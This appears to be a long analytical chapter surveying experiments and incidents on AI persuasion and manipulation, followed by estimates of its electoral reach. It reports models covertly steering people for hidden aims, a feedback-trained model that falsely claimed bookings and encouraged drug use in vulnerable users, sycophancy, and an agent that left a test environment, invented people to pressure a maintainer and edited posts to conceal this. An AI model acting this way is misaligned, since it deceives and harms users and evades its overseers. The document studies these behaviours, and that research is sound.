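In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' instructions about the sponsored books varied.

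| How the reader shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias score zero.

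Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so showing those books first had very little effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade readers had a large effect compared with only showing sponsored books first, with a Dahl's *M* of 0.34, well above the 0.20 for signing petitions.

But very little depended on the choice. The researchers afterwards offered each reader a dollar in place of the book, and in every group between 61 and 70 per cent took it, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Salvi and colleagues argue that persuasion must have produced real conviction, because readers whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. This suggests that the persuaded readers liked their books no less than the others did, but most people in the experiment would swap their book for a dollar, and people who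 care little about a choice are easy to steer.

The models praised the sponsored books lavishly and fitted the pitch to the tastes the reader had described. Readers' choices were more closely associated with the models adding caveats to the other books or describing them in a flat line or two. The models rarely made things up. The financial adviser who told her client only true stories used much the same method. Because the models chose their tactics as each conversation went along, the tactics may not have caused the readers' choices.

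When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the models toned these tactics down, and the share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. The concealment still worked, since only 14.6 per cent of these readers reported noticing any bias.

Warning people and labelling the books lowered the share by only 5.7 points. Chance could explain that drop, but a true reduction of about 12 points is also consistent with the standard errors. The team tested the labels two weeks after the unlabelled version, with newly recruited readers, so this comparison is a little weaker than the ones within each batch. Oddly, readers shown "Sponsored" labels scored only 35.1 per cent on detection. They may have thought the question was about whether the chatbot was biased, and not connected that with the labels.

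The researchers, standing in for an advertiser, chose the aim and decided to conceal it. The only personal knowledge the models used was what each reader had just told them. At worst, a reader ended up with a slightly less interesting book.

### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

A chatbot with a hidden aim can pursue it by fair arguments or by tactics such as guilt and false urgency. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how much such tactics add to a chatbot's influence. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret aim of moving them towards one side. The researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative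 tactics on half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or make things up.

Another model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to use them. When Gemini was given only the secret aim, it still sometimes tried to frighten people or make them feel guilty, and 8.8 per cent of its replies contained at least one of the tactics.

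The additional tactics had surprisingly little effect, except on health. On policy, both versions of Gemini did better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition, and there was no significant difference between the two. In the investment studies, the tactics made more people firmer in a view they already leaned towards, but did not detectably change how many switched sides or staked their bonus. On health, the version with the tactics got more people to switch sides, and the version without them was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

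People tended to change their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt the world around them. Gemini may have resorted to guilt with people who were already refusing to change their minds, so this does not prove that guilt backfires.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most participants in the field's studies have been recruited in Britain and America, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

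Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had found much the same about tactics in a smaller experiment. They asked 233 people to imagine having a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend. Each problem came with one good option and three bad ones. When the problem was choosing a product, one bad option was a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, modelled on online scams.

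Some participants discussed the problem with a version of GPT-4o that tried to help. Others got a version with a hidden scoring system, which awarded it 100 points for steering the person to one bad option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third version had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Moved to a bad purchase | Moved to a bad way of coping |
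|---|---|---|
| Help the person | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's summary gives somewhat different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the helpful version and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden aim.) With the hidden aim, *M* was about 0.3 in both kinds of problem, and adding the list of tactics did not increase it. About 87 per cent of the people who talked to the version with only a hidden aim still described it as helpful.

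These effects are large, but participants had no money or friendships at stake. A person deciding what an imaginary shopper should buy has little reason to argue with the assistant. All three versions of the assistant also had the participant's scores on a personality test, so the experiment can't show whether knowing someone's personality helps a manipulator. More than a quarter of purchase decisions got worse after a conversation with the helpful version, which suggests either that the options were hard to tell apart or that GPT-4o was not a good adviser.

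Both experiments suggest that giving a model a hidden aim produces most of the effect. A model that already writes persuasively needs to be told only which product to promote, not which psychological tactics to use. Such influence is difficult to police, because a search for threats and guilt trips may find nothing in a conversation that has cost the user a lot of money.

Researchers often use a language model as the victim to avoid the ethical problem of manipulating people. *CogManip* (2026), a test of covert manipulation, does this. The substitution may affect the results. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in artificial conversations they generated for comparison than in Gemini's conversations with real people.

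### Invented people on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, a University of Zurich team ran an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. The team had language models post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view changes gives the commenter who changed it a token called a delta.

The models posed as people, and some invented experiences to support their arguments. One account claimed to be a male victim of rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some posts, a second model first read the author's Reddit history and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics for use in the comment.

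According to the team's draft, comments earned a delta about 18 per cent of the time when they used these guesses and about 17 per cent when they did not, compared with about 3 per cent for human commenters. So the personal profile seems to have made almost no difference, even in a real forum.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The team did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, many of whom write only a quick sentence. People who post on this forum have asked strangers to change their view, and they can award a delta when they concede only a small point. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later.

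Other researchers can't settle these questions because the team never formally published the study. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, forum members were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but the advice was not binding. The researchers said they had reviewed each comment for harm before posting it, but they still let people discuss rape with an invented victim without giving them a chance to refuse.

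There is a stronger case for calling this manipulation than there is for the sponsored books. The team intended to change people's views, hid both that aim and who was speaking, and invented the experience that gave the speaker credibility. But the figure of 17 or 18 per cent doesn't measure how much the lies contributed, because the draft did not compare the invented identities with honest AI accounts making the same arguments.

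### Learning whom to exploit

A model can learn to manipulate people without being told to if its training rewards manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on its users' ratings. They started with a small, well-behaved Llama model. Other models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the Llama model towards the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

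In one setting, the chatbot was a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. Users did not like hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that it had booked the trip. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Users would find this much harder to recognise as deception.

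In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Only 2 per cent of the simulated patients gave it a thumbs up for encouraging something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to identify these patients from information about them and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while still giving the other 98 per cent sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language detected no change. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did not help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the total.

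The chatbot used personal knowledge to work out who could be exploited, rather than to fit an argument to a listener. This difference may affect how we should interpret the persuasion experiments, which found that personal information adds very little on average. If personal information let a model move 2 per cent of people by 50 points and made no difference to anyone else, it would add only one point to the average. An experimenter would reasonably report a small effect, even though the effect on those 2 per cent was large.

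The experiment used only simulated users, and they liked bad advice because the researchers had told them to. The researchers had also described the susceptible patients as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although they got similar results without that hint. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if such users exist. It doesn't show how many there are or whether a company's other safeguards would stop the manipulation.

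The model's intent is hard to judge. When the researchers let it reason in writing before replying, its reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the patient. It may have learned to produce excuses for whatever earned approval. In any case, the manipulation was hidden mainly from the developers, who would have seen a model that behaved well with almost everyone.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

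Something similar happened to a real product a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised nearly everything people told it, including absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials seemed to like it.

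OpenAI wanted people to enjoy the product and did not intend to deceive them. The flattery was obvious enough that people were sharing jokes about it almost at once. It could still do harm, because praise that looks ridiculous to others may feel long overdue to the person receiving it.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored still had a warm manner, and many users had become attached to it. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some of them wrote that they had lost a friend, and others complained that the new model was cold or worse at their work. Earlier experiments had found that people hesitate to switch off a robot when it protests. In this case the users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

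An AI system that many people love might therefore have some protection from being shut down without persuading any engineer. But users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its removal from ChatGPT by only six months. OpenAI removed it in February 2026, despite renewed protests, after saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

### Users who hand over their judgment

Online protests come from the most devoted users and are weak evidence about everyone else. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and rate the risk that users would come to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act in ways that did not fit their own values.

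Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Evidence that something had gone wrong was even rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a partner a message that Claude wrote and regretting it immediately, and some of them said "It wasn't me". In a service with 100 million conversations a day, users would seem to have adopted a false belief in 48,000 of them at the same rate.

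The true rates could be higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately, and someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But without a comparison group, the researchers can't tell whether a man who thinks the police are following him would have ended up just as sure of it after talking to a friend or to no one.

Users led most of the worrying conversations. Some asked Claude to agree that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, and it did, sometimes writing "CONFIRMED". Others asked whether their partner was a narcissist, and Claude gave a verdict after hearing only one side. Some had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

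The most dependent users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Some dismissed their families or therapists as no help and worried about losing access to Claude. A few called it "Master". Conversations with at least a moderate risk were more likely to show actual harm when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. The attachment may not have caused the harm, since a crisis can make a person both cling to a chatbot and make bad decisions.

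Most of this was not manipulation by the definition used here, because Claude had no hidden aim and usually gave people what they had asked for. It knew a great deal about some of them because they had told it. Still, someone who asks a chatbot when to shower has given it more power over her day than any experimenter obtained with a hidden scoring system. Nobody was using that power, but an advertiser who could add one line to the chatbot's instructions might find it much easier to sell to her than to the readers choosing free books.

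It isn't clear that commercial incentives discourage this kind of dependence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received more thumbs up than average. Williams and colleagues trained on this same signal in their simulation, and OpenAI added it before the flattering update. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who send ratings may have changed.

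### Fake accounts in a security test

A deceptive model can also have an aim that its operator never gave it. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model with the fake identities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to find protected information in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model went outside the simulation and submitted a harmful change to a real software project that anyone can contribute to.

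Such projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. The model looked up this project's maintainers, invented several people, and used these fake people to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

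Nobody had told the model to deceive people, but the institute had given it internet access, switched off some of its safeguards, and not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

The model may have thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The institute and Anthropic investigated this afterwards, and Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports their October findings. In replays, Mythos 5 continued even after repeated information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When asked, it often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm. Its written reasoning still frequently treated real targets as simulated,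 which may have been a mistake or an excuse. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original run, and it launched the attack 83 per cent of the time. Three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, so the situation alone does not explain the behaviour.

This was intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because the false identities make sense only as part of a plan to get the code accepted. The model also concealed what it was doing and collected information about particular people. None of this persuaded the maintainer, who could read the code and did not have to rely on anyone's word about it. Still, AISI thought that some of the attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

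### Rules on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. One ban covers techniques that work below the level of awareness or are deliberately manipulative or deceptive, if they impair people's ability to decide for themselves. Another covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is likely to.

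This rule would probably allow a chatbot to secretly steer people towards a sponsored novel, but might well prohibit one from encouraging a patient to take drugs. The second ban does not neatly fit the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because its list of weaknesses doesn't include being gullible or lonely. The harm requirement also makes it hard to stop a system that does a little damage to each of several million people. A voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models goes further in one respect, by asking those with the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation themselves.

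Developers have not agreed on how seriously to take that risk. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities tracked by its Frontier Safety Framework, and it used an earlier version of the studies described above to test Gemini 3 Pro. But in April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks, saying it would address the problem in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. Ten days later, it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The old rule covered models that could change people's beliefs on a dangerous scale, so keeping it would probably not have stopped a model whose fault was agreeing with everybody.

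## How laboratory effects compare with influence in the real world

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. The experiments in which models out-argued champion debaters seem to support his prediction. But nobody has found clear evidence that anyone has swung an election with such models, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use them by late 2026. Three writers tried that autumn to explain why.

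Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experiments but thinks getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The conversations cost very little to run, so most of the money presumably goes on getting people to have them.

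Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, ranks AI between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesman or a diplomat, at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because his definition of persuasion is broader and includes attracting attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies. A model could be the best in the world at arguing in a chat window and still be mediocre at all of these. He also trusts his overall impression that little AI persuasion is happening more than the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty.

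Linch's impression is hard to check, and he himself gives a reason to think that experiments sometimes understate what models can do. OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of arguments written by people on r/changemyview, but in the covert Reddit experiment the models reached about the 98th. However, people on that forum ask for arguments, so the models had no trouble getting attention.

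Karthik Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that the laboratory results do not carry over. Participants in experiments have agreed to a long conversation, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser first has to get people to listen, and Tadepalli argues that AIs can't make them do that, even though they can out-debate them.

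### What campaigns usually achieve

The missing effects are less surprising given how little human campaigners change people's votes. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others, for example on the doorstep or by post. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero.

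They found two rare exceptions. Campaigns could change votes if the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Campaigns could also persuade people long before election day, but the effect appeared only when researchers measured it immediately, and it later faded. Persuasion worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

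The chatbot experiments with voters fit this pattern. David Rand says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that his team tested its chatbot some months before the 2024 election. The team measured the main effects immediately. Even an effect three or four times as large as that of a standard political advertisement may be very small by election day. The much larger shift in Massachusetts was on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

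Human persuaders also seem to lose most of their effect outside the laboratory. Professional canvassers moved people's opinions by 6.9 points in the experiment that compared them with AI, yet campaign contact in general elections seems to change almost nobody's vote. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the first measured opinions on British policies and the second measured votes for American candidates. Still, an AI that is nearly twice as persuasive as a canvasser could have almost no effect on a general election.

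Simon had made a similar case with Sacha Altay in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argued that people had exaggerated the danger of generative AI to elections, because mass persuasion is difficult with any tool and voters have no more time to read than before. But most of their evidence from elections concerned posts, images and videos, so it is less informative about conversations with AI.

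DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes an early attempt to have AI talk with voters. Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio in 2024, let a company's AI telephone voters for him. It made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, but nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

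AI played a much larger part in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than in the 2024 campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the whole 2024 campaign. According to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), by 11 October 2026 it had found 220 such advertisements, which cost more than $137 million, and Republican sponsors had paid 88 per cent of that amount. Tadepalli gives a later total of at least $187 million.

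The Republicans then did badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, and Tadepalli considers this error his strongest evidence. He reasons that if AI messages had been changing minds, the party that sent most of them would have gained support late in the race, and the polls would have missed part of that gain.

But viewers only watched these advertisements and did not converse with an AI. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) describes one that used AI-generated pictures to make a Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, appear to laugh at cards reading "Celebrate 9/11". The Wesleyan researchers write in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) that some sponsors used AI only to improve the look of their footage. The main benefit may have been lower costs,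 since one advertising man said that a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000.

The AI-assisted political advertisements may not have been meant to change votes. Researchers at New York University suggested that such advertisements are probably better at mobilising supporters or raising money, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). The advertisements may also have put people off. In a survey that NDTV cites, 73 per cent of respondents disapproved of campaigns using AI to make images or videos.

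The polls are weak evidence. Polls taken in October would already include anyone an advertisement had persuaded in September, and pollsters often misjudge who will turn out. The Republicans might also have done slightly worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli's argument counts against the idea that AI gave one party a huge late advantage, but it cannot rule out an effect of half a point.

### How many people talk to a campaign's chatbot

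Campaigns also used AI to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. A person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a West Virginia district of nearly 900,000 people. The campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with the chatbot.

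Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such chatbots, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the firm's Marty Santalucia had said that between 5 and 10 per cent of people respond. Both figures can be right if most responses don't lead to a conversation, and some responses are presumably requests to stop.

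Santalucia says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay for at least an hour, more than four times as long as the median conversation in the experiment with expert persuaders. (Tadepalli attributes this figure to the campaign with the 1.7 per cent response, but it is Vector's.) One woman, after half an hour or more, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said that she had never told anyone before. This account comes from a man who sells the service, and it shows that she confided in the chatbot, as people did in ELIZA, but not that she changed her vote. Neither report compares the voters who received texts with similar voters who did not.

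Even offering money doesn't seem to get many people to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of an August 2026 *Science* feature on AI persuasion, describes a test in which Yale researchers advertised on Facebook, offering people a small payment for such a discussion. The advertisement went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) exchanged at least two rounds of messages with the AI. This figure is second-hand, but it is close to Vector's.

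### The reach calculation

These rates make it possible to estimate how far a persuasive chatbot would move a whole population. Reach is the share of the population that actually enters into conversation with it. The average change is then roughly

population effect = reach × effect per conversation × share that lasts.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved people by 12.9 points and 1.9 points remained after ten months, so the share that lasted was about 0.147. With the reach of the Yale advertisement, the population effect is

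0.0091 × 12.9 × 0.147 ≈ 0.02 points.

The table repeats the sum for other levels of reach, assuming that a campaign contacts everybody.

| Who talks to the chatbot | Reach | Shift straight after (points) | Shift after ten months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shown the Yale advertisement | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| People texted by Vector | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| People texted by Parsi's campaign | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
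| Half the population, through an assistant they already use | 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |

No ordinary survey could detect a shift of 0.02 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation σ of 25 points, an experiment with a four in five chance of detecting an average difference *d* needs about

*n* = 15.7 × σ² ÷ *d*²

people in each of its two groups. For a difference of 0.02 points that is roughly 25 million people per group, and for 0.95 points it is about 11,000. (Asking people their opinion beforehand would reduce both numbers.) The laboratory effects could therefore be entirely real and still leave no visible trace at the reach that campaigns have managed so far.

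A better persuader would make little difference. Doubling the effect of each conversation would turn 0.02 points into 0.04, whereas expanding from the Yale advertisement's reach to half the population would multiply the result by 55. There may also be little room for improvement, since Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist quoted in the *Science* feature, thinks persuasion is already closer to its upper limit than to its lower limit.

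### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes one conversation per person. Suppose instead that people talk to the same persuader every month, that each conversation adds 12.9 points, and that 40 per cent of any earlier gain survives the month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. The gain just after each conversation then rises towards

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points,

and falls back to 8.6 points before the next. With half the population taking part, the average opinion would never drop back by much more than half, to 4.3 points above where it started. This is the most alarming version of the sum, and also the least certain, because nobody has tested whether the tenth conversation works as well as the first. In the quiz experiment, listeners became harder to mislead within ten questions.

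Rival persuaders can partly cancel out each other's effect on average opinion. If the country were evenly split and everyone talked only to the other side's chatbot, the effects in the American voter study (3.9 points towards Harris and 2.3 towards Trump) would move the average by just 0.8 points towards Harris, even though nearly everybody might have changed their views a little. An average can also hide people moving further apart. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) mentions a China-linked operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of politics. Even if it had worked perfectly, the average opinion might not have moved.

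Changed opinions also have to change votes, and the petition experiments showed that opinions and actions don't always change together. Suppose, as a pure guess, that 1 in 50 people who talk to a persuasive chatbot switches their vote. If the chatbot reached the same share of voters as the Yale advertisement, about 900 people would switch in a state with 5 million voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 1,800. That would have reversed the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but hardly any other statewide result.

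Reaching half of the voters would change the margin by 100,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. In 2024, Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than 2 points each, and would have lost the presidency without them. Even a shift of about one point on an attitude scale could therefore matter a great deal in a close election if all of it went in one direction.

Finally, people who answer a campaign's text are a self-selected group. They may be lonely, unusually interested in politics or already on the candidate's side, so the effect measured on paid volunteers may be larger or smaller than the effect on them.

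### Assistants that voters already use

The figure of half the population is less far-fetched than it looks, because people already consult AI assistants, which therefore don't have to attract their attention. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source of election information, though a source may influence people who do not rank it first. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 79 per cent of Americans under 30 see AI search summaries at least occasionally, and that about half find them somewhat trustworthy.

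The 12.9-point figure comes from conversations with a persuader, so it does not apply to a short summary. The experimenters told their models to persuade people, while a search engine is normally supposed to answer the question. An assistant would produce a result like the one in the bottom row of the table only if the company that runs it made it campaign for one side, or if somebody else influenced its answers.

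Campaigns are already trying to influence what chatbots say about candidates. A candidate for the board of the Denver area's transit authority found that chatbots did not recognise the office as real, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a website about elections, to help the models find the race. This helped voters, but other candidates now ask consultants how to improve what AI says about them, according to Marketplace.

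An AI system's answers can favour one side even if nobody planned it. Campaigns & Elections describes a test in which somebody asked Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do about healthcare. The answer cited none of his own pages, but its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. Nobody knows how many voters asked such a question, or what they did after reading the answer.

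AI could also help a candidate without persuading anyone. Convos, a company that runs campaign chatbots, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, and the campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact. Parsi used the scores to find people who strongly disagreed with him, and phoned them himself. If any of them voted for him, they would probably say that he had won them over.

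### Choosing between the explanations

Low reach is the best supported explanation of the puzzle. Reach is between about 1 and 2 per cent in Vector's figures, Parsi's figures and the Yale test, and the calculation shows that this alone would make the effect too small to detect. A field experiment could test this explanation by inviting a random half of a voter list to talk to a chatbot and later surveying both halves, including everyone who ignored the invitation. If low reach is the explanation, people who talked to the chatbot should change their views nearly as much as people in the laboratory did, while views across the whole list barely change. If they do not change their views either, Tadepalli would be right that experiments make persuasion too easy, and reaching more people would not increase influence much.

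Slow adoption certainly played some part. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026, and a consultant told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting. But wider adoption may not bring more replies, because a voter who gets twelve texts a week inviting them to chat may stop answering any of them. If slow adoption explains the missing effects, they should appear first where campaigns adopted chatbots early and grow as others follow. If nearly every campaign uses chatbots in 2028 and the effects are still missing, slow adoption does not explain their absence.

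There is less evidence that opposing messages cancelled each other out. Both sides would have to use the technology effectively for that to happen, and spending on AI advertisements in 2026 was extremely one-sided. The chatbot users CBS News found were mostly Democrats, although experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster. The best test is a ballot measure where only one side uses a chatbot. If opposing messages do cancel out, opinion should move clearly there, and much less where both sides use one.

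The hardest explanation to rule out is that the influence exists but has not been measured. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's reports on foreign influence operations. The first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones may be easier to catch. Hinds and colleagues think the main danger may come from the scale and coordination of AI content, even if each message has a modest effect. Such influence would be difficult to trace to any one message.

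The companies that run today's AI assistants could do a simple test before the next election. They could randomly assign users to two versions of a model that describe a candidate differently, then ask those users what they think of the candidate. A survey of about 11,000 users of each version could detect an average difference of one point in their opinions.

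## Whether influence over people amounts to control of a society

Even if half the country talked to one AI assistant that was more persuasive than any human, the assistant or the company behind it would not necessarily control the country. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. That is a lot for a quarter of an hour of typing, but about half of the opponents still did not support the position. Social control includes determining what people do when they resist, so a ruler needs some way of dealing with those who remain unconvinced.

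Future AI systems may convince more people than current ones do. Most critics of the claim that AI could control people think this would still not be enough to control a society, though two of the best-known critics began by doubting that AI would become that persuasive.

### Persuading people against their own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". They think human limits matter as much in only a few real tasks as they do in chess. In persuasion, as in forecasting elections, they expect considerable error that greater intelligence can't remove, and they think people already do almost as well as that error allows.

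Narayanan and Kapoor complained that earlier tests of persuasion by AI had asked participants to do little or nothing against their self-interest. In one set of tests, some people only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without an AI asking them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains untested in the form in which they made it. The donation experiment of 2026, which the AI won easily, would refute a prediction about persuasion in general, but participants could give away at most £1, a twentieth of the sum they had already found unconvincing. Someone who gives a few extra pence to a children's charity may also think the money well spent. Other experiments have not required much more of participants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured effort partly by how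 often people clicked in a tedious task, and a conversation with the AI added 2.3 clicks.

A proper test is hard to define, because hardly anyone is persuaded by an argument to knowingly act against their own interest. Victims of fraud, for example, believe they are investing. If deceived people count, the quiz experiment in which Claude cost its listeners money is relevant, but it compared Claude with ordinary members of the public, and the prediction concerns trained persuaders. A professional swindler is presumably much better at deceiving people. No ethics committee will let researchers try to take people's savings, so the first evidence may come from police investigations.

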